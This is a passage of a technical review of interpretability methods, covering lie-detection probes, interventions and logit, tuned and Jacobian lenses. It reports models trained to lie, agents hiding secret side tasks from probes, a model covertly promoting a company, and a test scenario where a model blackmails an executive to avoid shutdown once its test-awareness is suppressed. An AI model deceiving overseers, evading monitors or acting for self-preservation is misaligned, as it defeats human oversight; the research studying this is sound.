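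The probe design of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had a median balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.85 on models prompted to lie, but 0.52, close to the chance level of 0.5, on models trained to lie. The AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold for calling something a lie, fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so part of the problem was a threshold that no longer fitted. The balanced accuracy of a "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.81 to 0.65. It still scored 0.85 on models prompted, rather than trained, to keep the same secret about gender, so the training itself probably made those lies harder to detect. Cooney and colleagues also found an error in the code that set the threshold in the 2025 study. Correcting it reduced the share of deceptive responses caught at a 1% false-positive rate from at least 96% to 73.2%.

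Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got much better results with more data and larger probes. They collected 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds, in which a false statement contradicts something earlier in the same transcript, so labelling them doesn't require guessing what a model believes. Their largest probe is a small transformer that reads six layers and many tokens at once. They tested the probes on AI agents with a secret side task, after adding the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and the answer "No" to the transcript. The best probe had an AUC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that read the agent's actions. Performance was still improving at the largest training set.

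They also tested seven of the models from Cooney and colleagues and an eighth of their own. The probe's AUC was above 0.90 for five of the eight, with a median of 0.908. But a much simpler method, which compares the probabilities the model gives to an admission and a denial when asked whether it was truthful, had a median of 0.913. For these models, then, the probe revealed little beyond what the output probabilities already showed.

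The eighth model secretly promotes a fictional company, but only to business customers. The probe caught 94% of the lies when the model denied this to business customers, but flagged only 2% of the same denials to customers on the free plan. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model plays a different character for free-plan customers, one that has no such goal to lie about. Von Klinski and colleagues, by contrast, count a probe as failing if it follows a character's beliefs instead of those of the default assistant. Both ways of judging a probe are reasonable, but the choice between them can determine whether it looks accurate or useless.

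Deception is also unlikely to be a single property with a single direction. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 probes and attributes 70.6% of the variation in performance to the design of the system prompt, more than to the layer or the training data. The best single probe raised the AUC by 0.032 over the baseline, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception after seeing the results raised it by 0.108.

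A probe with a high AUC can still be a poor detector, because a monitor has to work at a very low false-positive rate. If one message in 1,000 is a lie and a probe flags 1% of honest messages, it raises about ten false alarms for every lie. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified claims by AI agents had an AUC of 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of cases at a 2% false-positive rate and 18.9% at 1%.

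### What high and low accuracy mean

A probe's high accuracy on new inputs is evidence only that a classifier of its kind can predict these labels from this layer on similar inputs. To say that the probe decodes truth or part of speech, a researcher also has to rule out other properties that correlate with the labels. High accuracy also doesn't show that the network uses the information. Researchers test that by removing or editing the information.

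Low accuracy supports even weaker conclusions than high accuracy does, because the information may be in another layer, at another token, or in a form that a linear probe can't use. Sometimes the probe is trained on the wrong labels. In Othello-GPT, a network trained on moves in the board game Othello, linear probes did badly when pieces were labelled black or white, but well when they were labelled as the current player's or the opponent's.

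A score far below chance is also easy to misread. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, trained language models on a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should tell it to an ally but tell a rival the opposite. The true bit and the required answer always match with an ally and always differ with a rival, so a probe trained only on ally conversations could be tracking either. For a version of Gemma 2 9B that lied to every rival, such a probe had an AUC of 0.006 on the rival conversations. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same hidden states, so the low score is not evidence that the model had learned to hide the truth from the first probe.

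The second probe had about twice as many examples, and it may have read a copy of the bit from the prompt, so the result shows only that the information was still there. Jayabahu also trained two probes that were 100% accurate on ally conversations with Llama 3.1 8B. On the same rival conversations, one had an AUC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

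## Whether the network uses the information a tool finds

A probe can decode information that has no effect on what the network does. Suppose a network scores film reviews, and one of its layers produces a hidden state of two numbers. The first, h₁, measures how positive the review is. The second, h₂, is 1 if the review is in French and 0 if it is in English. The rest of the network computes the score as 3h₁. A probe can identify the language from h₂ with 100% accuracy, but changing h₂ doesn't change the score.

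Real networks contain unused information too. In 2020, Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues found that language models encode linguistic properties even when their task doesn't require them. The probe's accuracy is therefore very weak evidence about whether the review scorer treats French reviews unfairly.

### What would make a hidden state a representation

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes three conditions from the philosophy of cognitive science. A layer's hidden states represent a property of the input if:

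- they carry information about the property
- the network uses this information to perform its task
- a hidden state can be wrong about the property

Harding treats these as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a complete definition. In one example, a version of BERT that classifies sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical wrongly labels "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical. One possible explanation is that BERT represents "waltzes" as a verb. For this to be true, the hidden states must carry information about parts of speech, BERT's classification must depend on that information, and the hidden state for "waltzes" must wrongly represent the word as a verb.

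A successful probe is evidence that the hidden state contains the information. The usual objection is that this condition is too easy to meet, since even h₂ meets it, and so do most untrained networks if we allow complex enough probes. Harding therefore relies on the other two conditions to rule these out. When testing for use, Harding also considers only probes that could plausibly resemble how later layers read the hidden state, such as linear ones, though which probes qualify is an open problem.

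To test for use, a researcher reduces the information about the property, leaves everything else as it was, and checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a model completes "The man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If removing information about singular and plural makes each 50% likely, the model was probably using that information. If the model switches to "was", the intervention has damaged something else. The same numbers in a hidden state carry information about many properties, so changing one property without affecting the others may be impossible. Harding suggests training probes for other properties and checking that their predictions stay about the same, but this covers only the properties researchers think to test.

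Whether a network uses information also depends on the task. A hidden state might represent French when a model translates but not when it scores reviews. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying representation to a task makes claims about representation less general and so less useful as explanations. This loss of generality seems acceptable for experiments, because testing use requires choosing a task anyway.

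The third condition exists because explanations should cover failures as well as successes. To test it, a researcher takes an input the network gets wrong, changes the hidden state to match the correct label, and checks whether the output improves. If BERT accepts the sentence once its hidden state marks "waltzes" as a noun, the proposed explanation meets the condition. *Representation in large language models* omits this condition, partly because a mostly inaccurate representation can still produce reliable success. For example, an animal that treats every rustle as a predator is usually wrong but survives, and correcting its mistakes might not help it.

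Many neuroscientists use a simpler standard, which Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) also adopt in *Representation biases*. A pattern of activity counts as a representation if we can reliably decode its content and if changing the pattern alters behaviour as expected. Most experiments on neural networks test these two conditions, but the exact content can remain uncertain even when both hold. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) discuss an experiment that altered a model's choices by applying a change to a hidden state, computed from an edited description. They point out that the state could be a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards a particular output, since all three would respond to the change in the same way.

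### Erasing, adding and swapping

Most interventions change a hidden state h along one direction v, which has length 1:

| Intervention | New hidden state | What the researcher checks |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing | h − (h·v)v | Whether the output gets worse |
| Adding (steering) | h + αv | Whether the output changes as if the feature were stronger |
| Swapping (patching) | h + (h′·v − h·v)v | Whether the output follows the other input, whose hidden state is h′ |

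A positive French review might have the hidden state (2, 1) and a score of 6. Erasing the direction (0, 1) gives (2, 0) and leaves the score at 6, while erasing (1, 0) gives (0, 1) and lowers the score to 0. Replacing the review's component along (1, 0) with that of a negative English review at (−1, 0) gives (−1, 1) and changes the score to −3, the same as the English review's.

The result can be misleading if v comes from a probe. If most of the French reviews in the training data are positive, a probe for French might learn the direction (0.6, 0.8). The dot product of (2, 1) with this direction is 2, so erasing it gives (0.8, −0.6), and the score falls from 6 to 2.4. The score falls because the erasure has removed some of the information about how positive the review is, although it looks as though the network uses the review's language.

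Erasing information can also fail to show that the network uses it, because the network may hold another copy elsewhere. Thomas McGrath and colleagues also found in 2023 that some parts of language models become active only when another part stops working.

A swap can replace a whole component's activations as well as a single direction. For example, a researcher can run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", store one layer's activations, and insert them while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the model answers "Paris", that layer carries information about the landmark. Jack Lindsey and colleagues did something similar with learned features in 2025. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, suppressed a feature for Texas and activated one for California. The model answered "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld regard this kind of test as the best available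 standard, because the interpretation leads to a prediction that could have been wrong.

### Erasing grammar from BERT

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether BERT uses the grammatical information that probes find. They trained a linear probe for a property on BERT's final hidden states, erased the directions it used, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until no probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the edited hidden states to BERT's word-prediction step, which had been right 94% of the time before the erasure.

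Erasing any large number of directions damages a hidden state, so they also erased the same number of random directions for comparison:

| Property | Directions erased | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after erasing the property | Word accuracy after erasing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Parts of speech (45 types) | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
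| Parts of speech (12 types) | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Starts of phrases | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Ends of phrases | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The results for parts of speech are good evidence that BERT uses this information, because erasing it damaged the model's predictions far more than erasing random directions did. For phrase boundaries, the probes were right about 84% of the time, compared with 59% for guessing the most common label, but erasing the information slightly improved BERT's predictions. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used it. Across the six properties, the correlation between probe accuracy and damage to predictions was only about 0.09, although six properties are too few to establish much.

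The result for grammatical relations is much weaker than it looks. BERT's hidden states have 768 dimensions, so erasing 738 directions leaves only 30, and erasing the same number at random did nearly as much harm. Elazar and colleagues also gave the erased labels back to the model and retrained its final step. Accuracy recovered fully for parts of speech but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so erasing grammatical relations had removed other information too.

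In these tests, BERT could see the word it had to predict, so it could mostly copy it. With the word hidden, as in BERT's original training, accuracy was about 58% before any erasure. Erasing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for erasing random directions. BERT may therefore make some use of phrase boundaries when it can't see the word.

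### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 by 8 board, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then changes colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022). The network received no rules and never saw a board. After training on 20 million random games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. A version trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves had an error rate of 0.02%, so the network had not just memorised games.

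Linear probes trained to predict whether each square was black, white or empty were wrong at least 20% of the time. Nonlinear probes were wrong 1.7% of the time at the best layer, compared with about 26% on an untrained network.

To test whether the network used this board, the researchers changed the hidden states of the latest move by gradient descent until the probe's output for one square changed to a different colour. If the network uses the board, it should then predict the moves that are legal on the edited board. The researchers compared these legal moves with the same number of the network's top predictions. For example, if three moves were legal and the top three predictions included only two of them, they counted two errors, one for the illegal prediction and one for the missed legal move.

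Over 1,000 edits, the network made an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when its unedited predictions were scored on the new boards. In another 1,000 edits, which produced boards that no legal game can reach, it averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the edit. The network's training contained no games with these positions, so this is strong evidence that it applies something like the rules of Othello to an internal board.

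Gradient descent might find odd changes that exploit the probe, much as it finds speckle in images. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, made the edits much simpler. Labelling discs as the current player's or the opponent's raised the accuracy of linear probes from 75.0% to 99.6%. The labels matter because the players alternate turns. Let m be 1 for the current player's discs and −1 for the opponent's, and t be 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. A disc is black when mt = 1, and a linear probe can't compute that product.

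Nanda and colleagues could change a disc's colour by adding a single direction at each layer, with an average of 0.10 errors. Removing a disc from the board gave 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73 without the edit.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account, in which the network first updates its board and then uses it to predict moves. But Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct moves sometimes appear in an earlier layer than the complete board. Their edits still worked on late positions, with 0.112 errors, so the network does use the board, but they think it has several ways of finding legal moves.

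These experiments make the network represent a false board, and it then makes the mistakes one would expect. Harding's test for misrepresentation instead corrects mistakes the network makes on its own. The version of Othello-GPT that Li and colleagues trained on championship games would be a good place to try this test, because its predictions were illegal 5.17% of the time.

### When a swap works through an inactive direction

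An intervention can produce a hidden state that no real input would produce, and the network's response may then reveal little about how it normally works. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how this can make a swap succeed for the wrong reason.

Their simplest example is a network that turns an input x into the hidden state h = (x, 0, x) and computes the output as 2h₂ + h₃, which always equals x. The first number has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always zero, so they call it dormant. The third carries x to the output.

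Suppose we swap along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) from the input 5 into the input 1. The hidden states are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1), and their dot products with the direction differ by 2.83. Adding 2.83 times the direction to (1, 0, 1) gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output for the input 5, although the direction doesn't include h₃, which normally carries the information. The swap works because the difference in h₁, which normally has no effect on the output, changes h₂, which is normally constant.

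Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. The model reads a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John then hands some milk to somebody, and it has to supply the missing name, "Mary". Earlier research had shown which attention heads pass on the order of the names, and found that the MLP block in layer 8 contributes very little. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless used gradient descent to find a direction in that block whose swap would make the model prefer "John". They found another in the residual stream, through which the information has to pass:

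| What they swapped | Reduction in the model's preference for the right name | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP block | −8% | 0% |
| The direction in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that can't affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that can't affect the output | 127.5% | 63.1% |

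The preference is the difference between the two names' logits, which averages about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1. Halving the difference would reduce the odds to about 6 to 1. A reduction of more than 100% means the model now prefers the wrong name on average.

In the MLP block, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that can't affect the output by itself, as in the small example. Such directions are common because at least three quarters of the block's dimensions have no effect on what it adds to the residual stream. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect, so this problem doesn't undermine swaps in general.

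Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that if a swap changes only 4.2% of answers, the method has failed to find anything. In their own experiments on another task, swaps changed about 85% of answers as predicted. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial effect still matters, since several components often perform a function together, and three components with effects of this size would change the answer.

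Wu and colleagues also apply the check from the table, removing the part of a direction that can't affect the output, to the three-number network. The direction (0, 0, 1) obviously carries the information. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping along this gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. The check would therefore reject the right direction, but only if the remaining part keeps its length of 0.45. If we rescale it to length 1, as the formula for a swap requires, the output is 5. The misleading direction also gives 5 when treated the same way, so the check still can't distinguish the two in this network. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in such a small example, because rotating the hidden state makes the two directions exchange roles.

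Wu and colleagues argue that these cases are discoveries about a network's geometry and that "illusion" is the wrong word. Whether they are right depends on the purpose. A dormant direction works well for controlling the output, but a researcher who relied on the direction in the MLP block to find where GPT-2 normally stores the order of the names would look in the wrong place.

The same problem affects attempts to edit facts in language models. Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that changing a layer's weights can alter a fact even if the layer doesn't seem to store it. Makelov and colleagues show that such an edit is roughly equivalent to a swap along one direction, so the edit too could work through a dormant direction.

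### Several explanations can pass the same test

A network computes XOR if it outputs 1 only when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Alternatively, it could check whether the first input is 1 and the second isn't, or the second is 1 and the first isn't. Both methods produce the same outputs through different intermediate steps.

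In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR. The network had two hidden layers of three units each, small enough to search exhaustively. They tested two candidate procedures for computing XOR by matching each intermediate step to a group of units and swapping those units' activations between inputs. Both procedures predicted the results of the swaps perfectly, and there were 159 ways of matching them to the units. Starting from the network instead, they found 85 parts that each compute XOR perfectly in isolation, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per part.

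The problem got worse as the hidden layers widened from two units to five, with the median number of perfect matches rising from 8 to 3,700. Training one network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, so larger models trained on many tasks may be more constrained. But a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

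Méloux and colleagues suggest that we may not need a unique explanation if we only want to predict or control the output. The lack of one seems more serious when we ask what a network represents, because "at least one input is 1" and "only the first input is 1" mean different things.

The results of these tests also depend on how complex a mapping we allow between an algorithm and the hidden states. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex. Researchers normally avoid this by allowing only linear mappings. A successful swap is therefore evidence for an interpretation only if we also assume something about how networks encode information. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a mapping should be.

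### Why the most visible features may not matter most

Researchers can test only the features they have noticed, and some are much easier to notice than others. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to compute two features from a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks learned both perfectly and reported them through separate outputs, so both features mattered equally.

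They then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each feature explained. The easy feature explained more than 50% and the hard one about 5%. When they plotted the hidden states along the two directions with the most variance, the states formed two distinct clusters for the easy feature and showed almost no sign of the hard one.

Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers. The first is 3 or −3 depending on the easy feature, the second is 1 or −1 depending on the hard feature, and each feature has an output that depends only on the sign of its number. If all four combinations are equally common, the variances are 9 and 1, so the easy feature accounts for 90% of the total variance. But reversing the sign of the second number changes the hard feature's output just as reliably as reversing the sign of the first changes the easy feature's.

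An activation atlas would probably have the same bias, because it groups hidden states by similarity. The states (3, 1) and (3, −1) are 2 apart, while (3, 1) and (−3, 1) are 6 apart. Training a sparse autoencoder would also favour the easy feature, since leaving it out gives a squared error of 9, compared with 1 for the hard feature. A probe would find both features equally well, but somebody would already have to know to look for the hard one.

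Part of the bias comes from the order of learning, because networks usually learn simple features first. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but did not close. The rest seems to arise because networks can compute a hard feature such as XOR in many ways, which spreads its variance over several intermediate patterns. The gap disappeared when they trained the hard feature first and also counted the variance from every pattern of its four inputs.

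They found similar biases towards features common in the training data and, in transformers, towards features the network outputs earlier. A different architecture or training method can shrink or even reverse these biases, so researchers have no simple correction that works for every network.

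## Reading a hidden state as words

A lens scores every token in the vocabulary, and the researcher reads the highest-scoring ones. Unlike probes and interventions, it doesn't require the researcher to choose a property to test first. All the lenses below use the model's own last step to compute the scores.

### The logit lens

After the last layer, a language model normalises the hidden state and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W, which has one row per token. A token's score, or logit, is the dot product of its row with the hidden state. In 2020 a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist applied this step to hidden states from earlier layers, as if the remaining layers did not exist. This is the logit lens:

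logit lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(h))

where softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The method works to some extent because each layer only adds to the residual stream, so much of what an early layer writes is still there at the end. But it assumes that a direction means the same thing in every layer. *U-Space* (2026) describes this as treating the layers in between as the identity, a map that changes nothing.

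Suppose that hidden states have two numbers, that the row for "cat" is (1, 0) and that the row for "dog" is (0, 1). A middle layer produces (2, 0.5), and the later layers rotate every hidden state by a quarter turn, from (x, y) to (−y, x). Leaving out normalisation, the scores are:

| Hidden state | "cat" | "dog" | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, read with the logit lens: (2, 0.5) | 2 | 0.5 | "cat" (82%) |
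| Final layer: (−0.5, 2) | −0.5 | 2 | "dog" (92%) |

The network is heading for "dog" all along, but the middle layer stores this in a direction that the logit lens reads as "cat".

### The tuned lens

The tuned lens, which Nora Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns a correction for each layer. In the general form that *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) gives for such lenses, the readout is

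softmax(W · norm(Ah + b))

Training adjusts the matrix A and the constants b until the readout matches the model's final output as closely as possible. In the example above, A would become the quarter turn and the lens would output "dog".

A map trained to predict the final output from a hidden state can use any correlation between the two, including correlations with things the model hasn't computed yet. Suppose one entry of the hidden state, s, is 1 when the text is about a spider and 0 otherwise. The later layers copy s to the score for "spider". They also look up the number of legs, adding 10 to the score for "eight" if s is above 0.5. Across many texts, the score for "eight" is exactly 10s, so when s is 1 the map gives "eight" a score of 10 and "spider" a score of 1, even though the model doesn't look up the number of legs until several layers later.

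### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026 Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), a team at Anthropic, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It uses slopes instead of a fitted map. The Jacobian is a table of how fast each number in the final hidden state changes as each number in an earlier one changes. For a model with 2880 numbers per hidden state, that is about 8.3 million slopes. The J-lens averages this table for each layer ℓ:

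J = E[ ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t) ]

The average covers every token t, every token t′ from t onwards, and a thousand prompts of 128 tokens each. The readout is then

J-lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

If J is the identity, the J-lens is the logit lens. In the rotation example, J is the quarter turn, so the J-lens outputs "dog". The J-lens also gives each token a direction in each layer, which is the token's row in WJ. At the middle layer, the direction for "dog" is (1, 0), which the logit lens assigns to "cat".

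In the spider example, raising s slightly from 1 raises the score for "spider" by the same amount and leaves the score for "eight" unchanged, because s is already well past the threshold. The J-lens therefore reads "spider". Neel Nanda's *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), written at Anthropic's request, gives essentially this explanation: a tiny change is too small to set off the later computations, so the slopes mostly reflect what is in the hidden state now.

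The explanation assumes that s is rarely close to 0.5. If hidden states were normally distributed and the output depended only on them, the average slope would equal the slope of the best-fitting line, a result known as Stein's lemma. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) uses a result of this type to relate the J-lens to the best linear readout, and attributes the differences between them to non-normal hidden states and nonlinear layers.

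Averaging over prompts matters because the slopes in one prompt also depend on how a concept is used there. Suppose that strengthening a direction raises "spider" by 1 in each of four prompts, and raises "eight" by 2 but only in the prompt about legs. The Jacobian for that prompt ranks "eight" first, while the average ranks "spider" first, by 1 to 0.5. But a single average for all contexts is rather crude. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) sorts each layer's hidden states into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each, and combines the results.

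Averaging over later tokens also matters. When a model processes "Michael Jordan", it retrieves facts such as "basketball" that are unlikely to be the next word but may well be useful later. Nanda points out that, in the paper's tests, versions of the J-lens restricted to the current token did only slightly better than the logit lens.

### Steps that the model never writes down

Gurnee and colleagues mostly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. When it completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* shows a Qwen model being given the same question. In another test, Sonnet copied a sentence about a painting after being told to work out 3² − 2 in its head. Partway through the word "crookedly", the readout changed from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven"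 in successively later layers. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the readout from the larger model Opus 4.5 showed 21, 42 and 49 in that order.

The lens can also suggest explanations that a reader might miss. In one safety test, Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results about Anthropic and ignored them in its reply. On the fabricated text, the J-lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that the model had taken the results for a prompt injection (text planted to manipulate it). Nanda found this impressive because that hypothesis had not come to mind on a first reading of the transcript.

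To compare the three lenses, Gurnee and colleagues wrote six sets of prompts, each with a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the next token. Of the three, the J-lens ranked these concepts highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small for two-step factual questions and for passages that evoke an unnamed concept, and large for the other four sets. The tuned lens came last. On a prompt asking for the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun, the tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the network onwards, while the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red".

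The lenses ranked differently at predicting the model's own next token. The tuned lens was best in every layer, and the J-lens was worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. But in the first third of the network, the tuned lens's matrix was practically the identity. Nearly all its advantage over the logit lens there came from the constants b, which are the same for every input, so this part of its success had little to do with reading hidden states.

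### Swapping one concept for another

To test whether the model uses the concepts in the readout, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged two concepts within a hidden state. They write the relevant part of the state as a combination of the two tokens' directions, with strengths a and b, and swap the strengths:

h′ = h + (b − a)v₁ + (a − b)v₂

Suppose "spider" has the direction (1, 0, 0), "ant" has the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the hidden state is (3, 0, 2). The hidden state is then 3 times "spider" plus 0 times "ant" plus a remainder of (0, 0, 2). Swapping the two amounts gives 3 times "ant" plus the same remainder, which is (1.8, 2.4, 2). Unlike the swaps in the previous section, this swap needs no second input.

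Some of the results were:

| Task | Swap | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs of the animal that spins webs | spider → ant | 8 | 6 |
| End of a rhyming couplet | fight → light | "coming fight" | "morning light" |
| Opposite of "small", asked in Chinese | big → long | 大 (big) | 长 (long) |
| Famous author in the language of a Spanish passage | Spanish → French | García Márquez | Hugo |

In the couplet, the swap also changed the word before the rhyme, so the model was using the planned rhyme to choose the words that lead up to it.

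Across 50 two-step questions with randomly chosen replacements, the answer changed as predicted 54% of the time for Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. A harder test used the same swap for different questions, such as replacing France with China in questions about capitals, languages and continents. The swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials at normal strength and 101 at double strength. At normal strength, it worked in 42 of 48 trials for countries but in none of 48 for number words. The swap failed most often when the original concept was only weakly present in the readout.

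Swaps of the intermediate concept, such as "spider", took effect at a median of about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, such as "eight" for "six". This is good evidence that the model uses the concept before it has computed the answer. The direction for "spider" might already contain some of "eight", so that swapping it changes the answer directly, but then both kinds of swap should start to work at the same depth.

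J-lens directions never account for more than 10% of the variance in hidden states, but they seem to matter a great deal for this kind of reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues also found directions for the intermediate concepts without the lens, by averaging hidden states from prompts that imply the same concept. They split each direction into a part built from up to 25 J-lens directions, typically 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping the J-lens part changed 61% of answers as predicted, compared with 28% for the much larger remainder. When they also held the J-lens part at its original value, swapping the remainder changed only 6% of answers as predicted.

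The same concept can be essential for one task and irrelevant to another. "Spanish" appeared in the readout about as often when Sonnet continued a Spanish passage as when it had to name the language. But the continuation stayed in fluent Spanish even when "Spanish" was replaced with "French".

Experiments in which the model writes a long response are harder to interpret. In one scenario, Sonnet acts as an email assistant that could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. It never did so in 180 runs. After the researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, and it called the scenario a test in 3% of runs instead of 71%. They conclude that recognising the test was one reason it had behaved well. Nanda objects that J-lens directions are, by construction, the ones that make a model produce particular words. Removing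 them may just stop the model from writing "this is a test", which would change the rest of its response.

Gurnee and colleagues also compare these directions to the global workspace, a proposed mechanism of conscious access in the brain, but the lens could be accurate even if that comparison is wrong.

### Mixed results on Qwen and GPT-2

Nanda and two junior researchers built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, from only 25 prompts. They used it to find the intermediate concepts in foreign-language prompts and the correct spellings of misspelled words, and swaps worked for both. Their tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because of mistakes in the experiments or because Qwen is a weaker model.

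On the two-step questions, swapping the intermediate concept changed the answers somewhat, but swapping the answer itself always worked better. We would expect this if "France" had an effect only because its direction resembles that of "Paris". Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy to require two steps. He may be right, but the evidence for hidden steps is still weaker in Qwen than in Claude.

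An example in *Towards Surfacing Model Algorithms with Meta-Tokens* avoids this problem. A model had to find the lowest common multiple of 27 and 90, which is their product divided by their greatest common divisor (2430/9 = 270). Replacing the direction for "9" with the one for "3" changed the model's answer to 810, which is 2430/3. The direction for "3" has no obvious reason to resemble "810", so the model was probably doing the division, though this is only one example.

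In an independent comparison on two much smaller models, the J-lens generally did worse than the logit lens. The comparison measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token over 60 prompts. On GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights, the logit lens did better at all 11 layers. On GPT-2 medium, the J-lens did better at 1 of 23 layers, where both lenses gave the token a rank of about 220. Fitting the J-lens on five times as much text made no real difference.

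This conflicts with the Claude results less than it seems, because the J-lens was also worse than the logit lens at predicting Sonnet's next token. The comparison did not test whether the lens finds intermediate concepts. The J-lens was also worse at predicting the five tokens after the next one, which is harder to explain away because its average covers later tokens.

There are several possible reasons. The logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, which leaves less to correct. The first few tokens of a text can also have abnormally large hidden states that distort the average. Leaving out up to 32 of them improved the J-lens's typical rank in early layers about twentyfold, though not enough to win. Nanda's team left out the first four. Models this small may also do very little multi-step reasoning within a single token, so there would be few intermediate concepts to find. A fairer test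 would use questions that GPT-2 can answer and whose intermediate steps are known, if there are enough of them.

### False positives and noisy early layers

Even on large models, some readouts make no sense, and others are misleading. After Sonnet processed the single word "shark", the J-lens also showed "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". Somebody who saw only the readout might conclude that the text mentioned a submarine. The readout is an unordered list, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from a question about legs or from a story about eight spiders. Nanda expects many false positives and recommends using the lens to suggest hypotheses and other methods to check them.

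Ferreira da Silva and Stefan Heimersheim developed a test that distinguishes feature directions from other directions by how a network responds when researchers push its hidden states along them. In this test, J-lens directions for 200 Chinese tokens in Qwen 3.6 27B did not behave like feature directions. Both the test and the J-lens had seemed to work well, so Ferreira da Silva now trusts each somewhat less. The J-lens directions may be rough approximations of the directions the model uses, which would also help explain why many swaps fail.

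In roughly the first third of the network, J-lens readouts are mostly noise. Either these layers contain nothing that words can describe, or the lens fails to read what they contain. *R-lens Making J-lens More Faithful on Early Layers* gives evidence that the lens is at least part of the problem. The R-lens changes how the slopes pass backwards through the network, using rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, the attribution method that VITAL uses for images. For example, it treats the normalisation factor as a constant, which should keep errors from building up over many layers.

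In one prompt, the R-lens read "Japan" at the word "sushi" in layer 2, compared with layer 14 for the J-lens. At "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, while the J-lens ranked it below 1,000th there. On nearly all the models tested, removing R-lens directions for intermediate concepts reduced accuracy on two-step questions more than removing J-lens directions did. On the smallest models, the R-lens readouts were again no better than those of the J-lens.

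### Concepts longer than one token

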